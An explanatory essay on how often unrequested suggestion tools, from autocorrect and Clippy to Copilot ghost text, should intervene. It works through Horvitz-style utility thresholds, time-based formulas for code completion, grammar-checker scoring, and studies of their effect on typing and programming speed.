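# How much should always-on writing and coding assistants suggest without being asked?

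## What does an always-on assistant do without being asked?

An always-on assistant is a program that runs while a person writes or codes and offers words, marks or corrections without being asked, often many times an hour. Anyone with a phone and a word processor probably uses several. Autocorrect replaces mistyped words, spelling and grammar checkers underline doubtful ones, phrase prediction proposes the rest of a sentence, and code completion proposes the next lines of a program. Unlike a chatbot, which produces nothing until someone types a question, these assistants take initiative, meaning that they offer, mark or change something the user did not ask for at that moment.

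The definition includes "at that moment" because people who install a coding assistant have already agreed to suggestions in general. Some go further and steer the suggestions. GitHub's documentation describes guiding its assistant, Copilot, with comments in the code such as "use recursion", which comes close to a request. The program still determines when and where a suggestion appears.

### One pause in typing

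Suppose a programmer has Copilot running in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. She opens a Java file, types `class Test`, and stops to think.

The assistant first collects context from the code before and after the cursor and from files open in neighbouring tabs. It puts this context into a prompt for a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. When GitHub (2023) tested Copilot with and without the code after the cursor, developers accepted 10% more of the completions they saw when that code was included.

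The model returns a body for the class, and software checks the text before it reaches the screen. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* describes a filter that removes harmful or offensive output, and GitHub lists further checks for relevance, code quality and matches with public code. The setting that checks for matches can leave the user with no suggestion, and GitHub's instructions list it as a possible cause when people get few suggestions or none.

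Those checks mostly concern the text, but an assistant can also estimate how likely the user is to want a particular suggestion at that moment. It then shows the suggestion only if that probability is above a cutoff, called the display threshold. Lowering the threshold gives the user more suggestions she wants, but also more that she doesn't.

If the suggested class body passes, it appears in grey ahead of the cursor as ghost text. Ghost text is one kind of inline suggestion, which is a proposed word, correction or piece of code shown where the user is working. The code doesn't enter the file unless the programmer accepts it. Pressing Tab accepts all of it, and in Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming environment, Microsoft (2025) added a shortcut for accepting a completion one word at a time. Pressing Escape or continuing to type dismisses the suggestion. Continuing to type takes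 no extra keystroke, but by then she has probably read at least some of the code.

Her reaction then goes into the telemetry, the log of what the system showed and what the user did next. GitHub's *Additional telemetry*, a notice from 2021, lists suggestions that users accepted, modified and accepted, or dismissed. A companion notice adds whether the code persisted afterwards, and lists predicting which suggestions people may find helpful as one use of the data, so today's reactions can shape later suggestions. The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept, and retained text is accepted text that is still in the document or code some time later. An override is a user's dismissing, ignoring or undoing an intervention. Overrides are hard to interpret because the log entry can be the same whether a programmer who keeps typing studied the class body and rejected it or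 never looked up from the keyboard.

### From silence to automatic change

Ghost text is a fairly strong intervention because it shows people finished words while they are still thinking. Other interventions are weaker or stronger, and most products use more than one.

| Form | What the user sees | Where it occurs | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Any assistant, below its display threshold | The user's text stands |
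| Marker | A sign that help is available | Collapsed next-edit suggestions | The user's text stands |
| Underline | A line under a doubtful word or phrase | Spelling and grammar checkers | The user's text stands |
| Offered text | The proposed words or code | Phrase prediction, code completion, next-edit suggestions | The user's text stands |
| Automatic change | The new text, already in place, which the user can undo | Autocorrect | The program's text stands |

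Phrase prediction and code completion share a row because they work almost identically. Microsoft's *Write faster using text predictions in Word, Outlook* describes predictions that appear as the user types, with Tab to accept one and Escape to reject it. A grammar checker usually covers two rows because it first underlines text, then proposes a correction when the writer clicks on it.

Next-edit suggestions are newer and harder to place in the table. Ordinary completion adds code at the cursor, whereas the feature VS Code (2025) introduced in February of that year proposes changes to code the programmer has already written. According to VS Code's manual, if she adds a parameter to a function, the assistant can propose updates to code elsewhere in the file that uses the function. An arrow in the margin shows where the proposed edit is. Pressing Tab takes her there, and pressing it again accepts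 the change. Some of these edits delete code. In Visual Studio she can also tick a checkbox to collapse the suggestions, so that she sees only an indicator in the margin until she clicks on it. This setting moves the suggestions from the fourth row of the table to the second.

Unlike everything above it in the table, autocorrect changes the document before the user acts, as the last column shows. The user then has to notice the change. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, by a historian of computing, praises the red underline because it neither interrupts writers nor corrects them, and they can deal with it when they choose.

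When a writer types the surname "Thier" in a letter, a spelling checker may underline it. This is a false alarm, an intervention when the user didn't need one or nothing was wrong, and it takes only a glance to check. Autocorrect may instead change the name to "Their". If the writer misses the change, the letter goes out with the mistake, and a spelling checker won't flag it because "Their" is a real word. But writers don't want to approve every correction of "teh". Correcting text without asking makes sense when the program is nearly always right and a wrong change is easy to spot, neither of which is true for surnames.

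An assistant also influences writers when it flags nothing. A writer who sees no red lines on a page may conclude that the page has no errors. This is a common example of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or relying on its silence, instead of checking for oneself.

### Four separate choices

The scale in the table is convenient, but it combines several choices that a designer can make independently. One is whether to intervene at all, which the display threshold controls. Another is when to intervene, since a grammar checker can mark a clause while the writer is still typing it or wait until the full stop. A third is how visible the intervention should be, from a small arrow in the margin to a window over the text.

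The remaining choice is how easily the user can reverse the intervention. The user can undo a single change or switch off the whole feature in settings, where the default matters because it applies until the user changes it. Users also have to notice a change before they can undo it, so an automatic correction that flashes briefly is easier to reverse in practice than a silent one, even if the undo key works equally well for both.

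### The argument of 1997

Researchers were debating how much initiative computers should take long before language models existed. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents the two sides in a pair of conference debates. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result within about a tenth of a second, and can reverse it. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built software agents, which she defined as programs that learn a user's habits and interests and use them to take initiative. Her Remembrance Agent, an early forerunner of today's assistants, ran inside a text editor and showed earlier messages from the sender of the e-mail on the screen.

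Maes argued that computer users were overloaded and that people with too much to do delegate. Computers held more and more material that their users had not put there, and users had less and less training. She granted that delegation has a drawback, since a driver who leaves repairs to a mechanic never learns about engines, but she thought the trade-off was fair. Shneiderman worried mainly about responsibility. He held that people take responsibility for results only when they can predict and control what the system does, and that talk of intelligent agents obscures who is answerable. For users of these tools, autonomy means control over when the tool intervenes and authorship of the result, and his concern covers both.

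Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, agreed that users must never feel out of control, and observed that the most successful agents had no visible character. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by welcoming adaptive algorithms behind the interface, as long as the interface itself stayed predictable.

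Ghost text looks much like that compromise, with a learning system underneath and a Tab key that always does the same thing. It only partly satisfies Shneiderman, because the programmer can predict what Tab will do but not what the grey text will be, so she has to read it. Maes also limited her claim to problems where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she doubted that agents could always be right. An unwanted completion usually does little harm, but a changed surname in a letter may do more.

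### Clippy

Microsoft ran the best-known test of unrequested help at about the same time. Office 97 came with the Office Assistant, an animated character that was by default a paperclip, officially named Clippit but widely known as Clippy. Steven Sinofsky, who ran the design team, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that Office had grown so complicated that people depended on a colleague down the hall who understood it, and the team wanted to build that colleague into the software. The assistant fell short of that in the example people remember best. When a user opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the paperclip appeared and offered help with the letter. Clicking "Yes" opened a complicated series of options, most of which went unused.

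In 2001 Microsoft turned its Office assistant, Clippy, off by default in Office XP, and according to its support site, the assistant was gone from Office 2007 onward. Microsoft's official explanation was that Office had become so easy to use that nobody needed Clippy (Microsoft, 2001). That was a sales pitch for Office XP and doesn't explain why people had disliked the assistant. Chris Pratley, a Microsoft manager quoted in Kennedy (2004), was franker. He said that about half of users liked the assistant, but that this was not good enough when many of the rest strongly disliked it.

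Clippy's unrequested tips in Office 97 came from a fairly simple set of rules rather than a statistical model of what users wanted, according to Horvitz's *Lumiere Project*. His group at Microsoft Research had built a prototype that estimated the probability that a user would welcome help and interrupted only when that probability exceeded a threshold the user could adjust. Office 97 adopted the group's methods for interpreting questions and context, but used them only when people called up the assistant themselves. The group had worried in advance that the rule-based tips would distract people. An earlier Microsoft post by Sinofsky, *More about learning from the past*, fits this account. His example of the statistical model at work is a user who chooses Print, cancels, chooses Print again and then clicks on the character for help.

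In *Hardcore Software*, Sinofsky puts some of the blame on the research. He judges that the technology was inadequate for deciding when to step in because Office had too many commands, and he still resents that a Microsoft researcher told *The Economist* that Office had used too little of it. Both men are defending their own part of the work. But Sinofsky singles out the letter prompt as the mistake, and a fixed sequence of keystrokes triggered that prompt. Clippy therefore provides little evidence about whether a system that estimates what users want could time its interruptions well.

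Users complained about the same prompt. Luke Swartz's Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, combined qualitative and quantitative studies of people's reactions. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz blamed both the concept and its execution and named the letter feature as the main fault. One student told The Crimson that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two".

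Microsoft put more than 25,000 hours of usability studies into Office 97, by Horvitz's count, and Sinofsky insists that people in the tests often praised the assistant. According to SIGCIS, Pratley's explanation for why testing missed the problem was that the design suited first-time use. That seems plausible, since a test session is mostly a first encounter and the irritation came from repeated identical offers. Such repetition causes override fatigue, the habit of dismissing suggestions without reading them after many have been unhelpful. *Clippy at 30* (2026), a hostile retrospective from Office Watch, criticizes the assistant for giving newcomers and twenty-year veterans the same tips, however often they refused them.

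Clippy never changed a word in anyone's document, so by the last column of the table it was milder than autocorrect. People hated it far more, which suggests that bad timing and high visibility can matter more than leaving the text alone. Users could turn it off from the start, but Pratley admits that it sometimes came back until Office XP fixed the problem. A column in MSDN (2011), Microsoft's magazine for developers, points out that the change in 2001 was to the default state of one checkbox. Clippy stayed in the product for another six years, but only people who ticked the box saw it.

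## When is an unrequested suggestion worth its cost?

Clippy's letter prompt took no account of how likely a user was to want help. Estimating that likelihood would have been an improvement, but the decision to interrupt also depends on how disruptive the suggestion would be. A 30% chance that someone wants help may justify a line of grey text but be far too low to justify a window over the page. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how to calculate the minimum likelihood that justifies a suggestion from the consequences of two mistakes: interrupting someone who doesn't want help and failing to help someone who does. Researchers still use versions of this short algebraic argument.

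### Four outcomes and one threshold

Suppose an assistant can act or stay silent, and the user either wants the help it could give or doesn't. That makes four outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. These values are invented:

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Assistant stays silent | 0.4 | 0.8 |

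Let p be the probability that the user wants help, given what the assistant has observed. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by p:

Acting: 1.0 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p)

Silence: 0.4 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p)

Plotted against p, the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of acting rises in a straight line from 0.6 to 1.0, while that of staying silent falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.4. Horvitz calls the probability at which the lines cross p\*. The user is better off with silence below p\* and with help above it.

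To solve for p\*, let C be the cost of an unwanted intervention compared with silence (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2), and let B be the benefit of a wanted one compared with silence (1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6). The lines cross where p × B = (1 − p) × C, which gives

p\* = C / (C + B) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. It is 50% if an unwanted intervention does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and 75% if the harm is three times the good.

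The ratio changes with the user's situation. An unwanted intervention does more harm when the user is concentrating deeply. If the utility of that intervention falls from 0.6 to 0.2, C rises to 0.6 and the threshold rises to 50%. Missing help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If the utility of silence toward someone who wants help falls from 0.4 to 0, B rises to 1.0 and the threshold drops to 17%. People near a deadline are often both rushed and absorbed, and with both changes the threshold is 0.6 / 1.6, or about 38%. That is higher than the original threshold, so an assistant that detected only the hurry would interrupt too readily.

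Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a close relative of this formula for AI agents that offer help unasked. They separate the probability that a user needs help from the probability that she would accept an offer. Their agent speaks when the chance of acceptance is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of missed help)

If missed help is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 25% when the need is certain and 50% when the probability of need is one in three. This seems sensible if the estimate of need is good. In one test, Fu and colleagues used uncalibrated estimates, meaning the probabilities didn't match how often users needed help. The moving threshold scored 70 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed help, while a fixed threshold of 50% scored 81.

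### Asking first

Horvitz then adds a third option, asking the user. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less useful than doing what the user wanted. If asking has a utility of 0.85 when she wants help and 0.75 when she doesn't, its line is fairly flat and crosses the other two at different points, giving two thresholds. With these numbers, the assistant should stay silent below 10%, ask between 10% and 50%, and act above 50%. The threshold for acting has doubled from 25% because the assistant can now ask when it is unsure.

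Asking is only worthwhile, though, if the question takes little time and attention. If both utilities of asking were 0.1 lower, it would not be the best option at any probability. This is probably the usual case in code completion, since reading "Would you like a suggestion?" takes about as long as reading a short suggestion. Ghost text already works much like a question, because nothing enters the file until the programmer presses Tab.

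The two thresholds work better for spelling. A program can change "teh" automatically, underline "Thier" and leave the choice to the writer, and ignore a word that is merely unusual.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to four options: staying silent, asking, offering help the user can reject, and acting. It also points out that an assistant that stays silent can still help later, so a suggestion has to be better than waiting for a better moment, not just better than nothing. A question is useful to the assistant only if the answer could change what it does next. *Vision* (2026), a paper on proactive assistants, proposes that the choice among these options should depend on why the assistant is uncertain. If a programmer hasn't decided what to write, for example, asking them won't resolve the assistant's uncertainty.

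### LookOut

Horvitz tried out the rule in LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut analysed the header, subject and body to estimate the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It used a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples. The examples were about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit.

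Horvitz's paper lists twelve principles for such systems, and several are meant to limit the damage when the system guesses wrong. One is to do less when the evidence is weak. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing an hour. Another is to make help easy to dismiss. If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while, waiting longer when she was more likely to want help.

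LookOut also had to time its offers well, because someone who wants to schedule a meeting still wants to read the message first. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on messages before calling up the scheduling service. They spent longer on longer messages, though not in proportion to the length, and LookOut delayed its offers to match.

Users could directly set the thresholds at which LookOut asked or acted, or enter their own utilities and have it calculate the thresholds. In manual mode, LookOut acted only when they clicked its icon, but it could display a red check mark whenever it would have stepped in, so a cautious user could see how accurate its guesses were before letting it interrupt. Horvitz reports no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so the project shows that software can apply the rule, but not that people got more done or felt less bothered.

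### The same rule in seconds

Few people could say whether an unwanted suggestion has a utility of 0.6 or 0.5. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem for code completion by measuring the programmer's time instead.

If the assistant shows nothing, the programmer writes the code herself. If it shows a suggestion, she spends time verifying it, and perhaps waiting for it. She then either accepts the suggestion and edits it, or rejects it and writes the code anyway. Write P for the probability that she accepts. Showing the suggestion saves time on average only if

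P × (writing time − editing time) > verification time + latency

Latency is the delay before the suggestion appears, and it counts only if she is waiting. Dividing gives the threshold:

P\* = (verification time + latency) / (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)

This is Horvitz's formula in different units. C is the time a rejected suggestion wastes, which is the numerator. B is the time an accepted suggestion saves, which is the denominator minus the numerator. C plus B therefore equals the denominator.

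Suppose a programmer waits half a second for a suggestion, spends 3 seconds verifying it, and spends another 6 seconds editing it if she accepts it. Writing the code herself would take 20 seconds. The suggestion saves her time on average if its chance of acceptance is above a threshold of 3.5 / 14, or 25%. At a 40% chance it saves her about two seconds on average, and at 10% it adds about two seconds.

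The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), gives the full derivation and its three assumptions. The first is that the programmer either accepts or rejects each suggestion, which is nearly true, since people browsed through alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions. The second is that editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code after a rejection. The third is that a rejected suggestion is no help, which is doubtful, because a programmer may reject five lines of code and still learn the name of the function she was looking for. If that saves her one second of writing, the threshold in the example falls from 25% to 19%.

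### Different people need different thresholds

The inputs vary widely between people and tasks. The first row of this table repeats the example, and all the timings are invented.

| Programmer and task | Verify | Latency | Write | Edit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3 s | 0.5 s | 20 s | 6 s | 25% |
| Fast expert, routine code | 2 s | 0.5 s | 8 s | 3 s | 50% |
| Novice who can follow the code | 8 s | 0.5 s | 60 s | 15 s | 19% |
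| Novice who struggles to follow it | 15 s | 0.5 s | 60 s | 25 s | 44% |
| Anyone halfway through a short word | 1 s | 0 s | 1 s | 0 s | 100% |

The expert has a high threshold because suggestions can save her little time. The two novices both write slowly, but they have very different thresholds because one of them also reads slowly. Being a novice is therefore not enough reason to show someone more suggestions.

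Suppose a product shows everyone any suggestion with at least a 25% chance of acceptance, and one comes up with a 30% chance. On average, showing it slows the expert down by one second, saves the first novice five seconds and slows the second novice down by five. The right threshold also changes for the same person, since an expert who opens an unfamiliar library may temporarily have a novice's timings.

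Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured some of these times in *Reading Between the Lines*, though on an old system. They had 21 programmers work on short tasks with the Copilot of August 2022, then watch recordings of their sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment. When programmers checked a suggestion before accepting it, they spent an average of 4.0 seconds before the decision and 7.0 seconds in total, including any later checks. With the latency, writing and editing times of the example, the 4.0 seconds give a threshold of 4.5 / 14, or 32%. The other 3 seconds come only after she accepts, so they count as extra editing time and raise the threshold to 4.5 / 11, or 41%. A designer who measures only the time before Tab will therefore set the threshold too low. When programmers accepted first and planned to check later, including the later checks raised the average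 from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds.

In the same study, participants accepted 80% of suggestions that appeared while they were checking suggestions, but 12% of those that appeared while they were thinking about new code to write. The first figure is high partly because people check suggestions that already look promising. Still, telemetry doesn't record what someone is thinking about, so an assistant has to guess at one of the most important factors in deciding whether to make a suggestion.

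The assistant also has to estimate how long verification will take. Mozannar and colleagues' best model, built from usage data, explained only 13% of the variation in verification time, little better than using the median for everyone. The filter they later trained on Copilot data therefore uses only the predicted chance of acceptance. The formula is sound given its assumptions, but nobody can yet fill in all of its terms for a particular suggestion.

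### How grammar checkers are scored

Researchers who build grammar checkers face the same trade-off, and the score they use to compare systems reflects how they weigh precision against recall. Precision is the share of a checker's corrections that are right, and recall is the share of a text's errors that it corrects. Raising the threshold for showing a correction usually increases precision and reduces recall.

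Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, describe a competition in which 13 teams submitted corrections of essays by students who weren't native speakers of English. The previous year's competition had used F1, which weights precision and recall equally. The organisers switched to F0.5, which emphasises precision, because they thought that users would accept a checker only if its corrections were highly accurate, and that a wrong correction was worse than a missed one. The formula is

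F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A checker with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 has an F0.5 score of 0.67. Swapping the two values lowers the score to 0.44, but F1 is 0.53 in both cases.

People usually describe F0.5 as weighting precision twice as heavily as recall, but when the formula is written in terms of counts, a wrong correction weighs as much as four missed errors. The score also implies a threshold for displaying corrections. The checker that scores 0.67 can raise its score by adding a correction only if that correction has more than a 53% chance of being right (0.67 / 1.25). Under F1, the threshold for the same checker would be only 27%. Some designers set stricter thresholds. *A Simple but Effective Classification Model for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) describes a system that changes a word only when the probability of the form it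 predicts exceeds a cutoff such as 90%.

F0.5 is still in use. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) justifies it by arguing that a system should suggest a correction only when it is quite sure. But Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, argue that the right balance depends on the user. Language learners need precision because a wrong correction can teach them a mistake. A native speaker proofreading a book mostly wants to find slips, and can easily dismiss a bad suggestion.

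Language models tend to correct too much unless someone trains them for the task. In Staruch and Graliński's English test, Google's Gemma2-9B had a precision of 45% and a recall of 69% with instructions alone. Training on corrected texts raised these to about 75% and 73%. They could then adjust the balance between the two with one setting, which controls how likely the model is to reuse the writer's own words. Making reuse less likely, within a narrow range, lowered precision from 77% to 67% and raised recall from 67% to 75%. A product could offer learners and proofreaders different settings of the same model.

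High precision doesn't necessarily save time either. In *Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (2022), five of the reviewers who worked with suggested corrections said reliability was critical, and one complained, "I have to read the entire sentence again anyway", to look for errors the system had missed. Under the four-to-one weighting, a missed error counts as fairly harmless. That is reasonable if the writer checks the text as carefully as she would without the tool. But if she assumes that a sentence with no red line is fine, a missed error does more harm than the weighting reflects.

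### Costs that are hard to count in seconds

Time is a convenient measure because people value it and software can record it, but Mozannar and colleagues themselves call it an incomplete stand-in for the costs of programming. The worked examples leave out at least four costs, some much easier to add than others.

Lost concentration is the easiest factor to include in the calculation. If a rejected suggestion makes the programmer lose her thread, she takes longer to write the code afterwards. The derivation in *When to Show a Suggestion?* initially allows for this extra time, then assumes it is zero. If she needs 22 seconds to write the code after a rejection instead of 20, the threshold for showing a suggestion rises from 25% to 34%. *PASK* (2026), a design for an AI agent that offers help unasked, uses a more general method, subtracting a weighted interruption cost from the value of the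 help. It is still necessary to measure how much a suggestion disrupts concentration, and the experiments on interruption give only a partial answer.

The formula can also include the average time lost to unnoticed errors. Suppose that 2% of accepted suggestions contain a bug that the programmer misses, that she wouldn't have written it herself, and that it later takes five minutes to fix. That adds an average of 6 seconds to each acceptance and raises the threshold to 44%. At 4%, the suggestions aren't worth showing at all. But telemetry doesn't record errors that nobody noticed. If the formula omits them, careless programmers see more suggestions than careful ones, because barely reading a suggestion shortens the verification time and so lowers the threshold. An average is also a poor way to treat rare disasters such as a serious security hole. For severe risks, Tang and colleagues propose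 a fixed limit that no amount of expected benefit can override.

Horvitz's rule doesn't easily account for a suggestion's influence on content, because it assumes that the user has a goal before the assistant acts and that the assistant's job is to guess it. A writer who is looking for a word may take the one on the screen and feel that it was what she meant. Since the suggestion partly caused her to accept the word, her acceptance can't show that she wanted it beforehand. A researcher could measure how far suggestions shift people's writing, but there is no obvious way to convert a changed opinion or a blander sentence into seconds of the user's time.

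Loss of skill is also hard to account for in the calculation, because no single suggestion causes it. Tang and colleagues include a term for long-term benefits that the user endorses, which can cover skill, but somebody has to choose its weight. The formula based on time moves the threshold in the wrong direction. If years of accepting suggestions increase the time a programmer takes to write code herself from 20 seconds to 30, her threshold falls from 25% to 15%. The assistant then shows her more suggestions because she has become slower without them.

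Letting users set the threshold, as LookOut did, avoids part of the problem because they don't have to put a value on anything. If the programmer in the example raises her threshold from 25% to 60%, she is in effect treating each suggestion as a loss of 8.4 seconds instead of 3.5. The extra 4.9 seconds can account for broken concentration or a wish to stay in practice, but not for harms she doesn't know about, such as bugs she hasn't found or a change in her writing she hasn't noticed.

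## Do inline suggestions make writing and coding faster?

Word suggestions on phones often take longer to read and pick than the typing they replace, and in several studies people who used them typed more slowly as a result. Code completion does better, probably because one suggestion can replace several lines rather than the last few letters of a word. But its benefits are smaller and less certain than the most famous figure, a 55.8% reduction in task time, implies.

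### Word suggestions on phones

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Quinn and Zhai (2016), *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*. People copied text on a mobile keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when their probability exceeded a threshold. When suggestions appeared more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard more, but typed more slowly on average. Because the researchers controlled when suggestions appeared, they could attribute the slowdown to the suggestions rather than to the kind of person who uses them.

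Better suggestions can reverse the result. In *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy*, Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) varied the accuracy of the suggestions and the device. Very accurate suggestions made people faster on phones and tablets but not on desktop computers, where people also used them less. People type so quickly on a full keyboard that even a good suggestion can't save much time.

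Much of the other evidence comes from observing how people use their keyboards. A 2019 study by Palin and colleagues measured about 37,000 volunteers typing on their phones. Those who used word prediction averaged 33 words a minute, against 35 for those who used no aids. Those who used autocorrect typed faster than those who used no aids. But these are correlations. The volunteers chose which aids to use, and slow typists may turn to prediction because they are slow.

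Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed*, addressed this problem by adjusting for natural typing speed among 15,162 mobile users. Slower typists did use suggestions more often, which explains part of the speed gap between people who use suggestions and people who don't. Using suggestions also slowed these typists down. The adjustment strengthens the evidence that suggestions slow typing, but people may still pick suggestions for words they would have typed slowly anyway.

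*The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020) analysed data from 150 of the 170 people recruited online to copy short phrases from e-mails. Words that people picked from the suggestion bar took 7.1 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 seconds for words overall. But the picked words averaged seven letters, while the average word in the collection of phrases had about four, so picking was if anything slightly quicker per letter. The times are also hard to reconcile with the participants' average speed of 33 words a minute, or less than two seconds a word.

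The researchers also found that people entered phrases more slowly when they picked a suggestion, but people chose when to pick one, so this is another correlation. The study's findings on hesitation are probably more useful. People paused for about a second between their last keystroke and picking a word, long enough for most of them to type several letters.

### Autocorrect

Autocorrect requires no reading or picking when it works, so it has a better chance of saving time. In the same study, Alharbi and colleagues recorded 1,238 automatic corrections, of which 93% were right. Fixing a wrong one took 5.5 seconds on average. At those rates, autocorrect saves time overall if each right correction saves more than about 0.4 seconds, which seems easy to achieve. When people fixed their own mistakes, it took them an average of 2.7 seconds per phrase.

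The researchers nevertheless found no significant difference in speed between phrases with and without automatic corrections. That comparison is biased against autocorrect, because it mostly acts when someone has made a mistake, and mistakes slow people down. The phrases it corrected might have taken longer without it. To measure the benefit properly, researchers would have to switch autocorrect on and off at random.

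Measuring speed also makes autocorrect look better than it is, because an error that nobody fixes takes up none of the typist's time. In 36% of the cases where autocorrect was wrong, people didn't notice the mistake or didn't bother to fix it. Many of the wrong corrections involved names, such as Diane and Omaha.

### What a simulated typist does

In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, Li and Feit (2026) built a computer model, WSTypist, to study how typists spend their time. The simulated typist learns by trial and error when to look at the keyboard, the text or the suggestions, and when to press a key or pick a word. It has to look at the suggestions to find out whether they include the right word, and its uncertainty about what it has typed grows until it looks back at the text.

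In the model, moving the eyes takes 0.2 seconds on average and picking a suggestion takes 0.76 seconds. A keystroke takes between 0.15 and 0.35 seconds, depending on the typist. Glancing once and picking a suggestion therefore takes about as long as typing six letters for the fastest typist, or three for the slowest. On average, the right suggestion appears just over halfway through a word, when about three letters of a seven-letter word are left. The slowest typist roughly breaks even on such a word, and faster typists lose time.

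This calculation leaves out the many times people look at the suggestions without picking one. Li and Feit based the model on data from 27 people, who picked a suggestion for 18% of the words they typed and only looked at the suggestions for another 38%.

The model reproduces these people's speed and use of suggestions fairly closely, but only if the simulated typist is rewarded for picking the right suggestion even when this saves no time. Adding this reward amounts to assuming that people like using suggestions, without explaining why.

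Li and Feit then changed the simulated keyboard and let the typists adapt to it:

| Simulated keyboard | Words with a picked suggestion | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suggestion bar | 20% | 43 |
| Bar that favours short words | 13% | 41 |
| Bar that favours long words | 24% | 49 |
| Best suggestion shown in the text | 31% | 52 |
| Best suggestion shown in the text and accepted as quickly as typing a letter | 34% | 54 |

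Favouring long words helps because each accepted suggestion saves more typing. Showing the best suggestion in the text, much as ghost text does, increases speed by 19% because typists can check their own words and the suggestion in one glance. The position of suggestions may therefore matter as much as their quality.

More accurate suggestions did not always make people type faster. Li and Feit raised the share of words that the keyboard correctly suggested from 20% to 80%. Typists picked more suggestions, but they also looked at them more often without finding the word they wanted, and at 80% their speed fell. A keyboard that was always right made them clearly faster. Li and Feit recommend that designers aim for 60–70% accuracy unless they can get well beyond 80%.

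That advice deserves some caution. Roy and colleagues found that very accurate suggestions helped real people type faster on phones, though their most accurate keyboard may have been closer to the one that was always right. The reward for picking suggestions may also make the simulated typists check them too often. Li and Feit have not yet tested their designs on people, and they describe the model as a way to choose which designs are worth testing.

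### Code completion

The 55.8% figure comes from a trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, the researchers randomly gave 45 of 95 freelance programmers access to Copilot and asked all 95 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%.

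The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but not that it halves programming time in general. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89%. Only 70 of the 95 programmers completed the task and the survey. The task was also favourable, since a small web server is a standard exercise and the programmers could check whether they were done with twelve automatic tests. Real projects rarely have such clear criteria for success. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its parent company, Microsoft.

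According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, every later estimate for a broader population has been lower. One of the largest comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, in which Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggested code completions. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant increased completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

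The researchers counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. Counting them captures ordinary work over a long period better than a laboratory exercise does. But a developer can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, so 26% more pull requests doesn't necessarily mean 26% more software.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on a task that involved editing ten unfamiliar files, and randomly assigned half of them to use AI. Engineers took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, but the confidence interval ran from 40% faster to 3% slower.

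The engineers in the Google trial had code completion, a feature that adjusted pasted code without being asked, and another that wrote code in response to a written request. The trial can't show how much each of the three contributed to the result.

In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues assigned 243 people, mostly students, to use completion, a chat window or no AI, and gave them 35 minutes to work through short coding tasks. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5, the strongest model used for completion, took 78 seconds less, and those with the weakest model took 10 seconds more. These figures combine completion and chat, but people performed similarly with either when the models were comparable.

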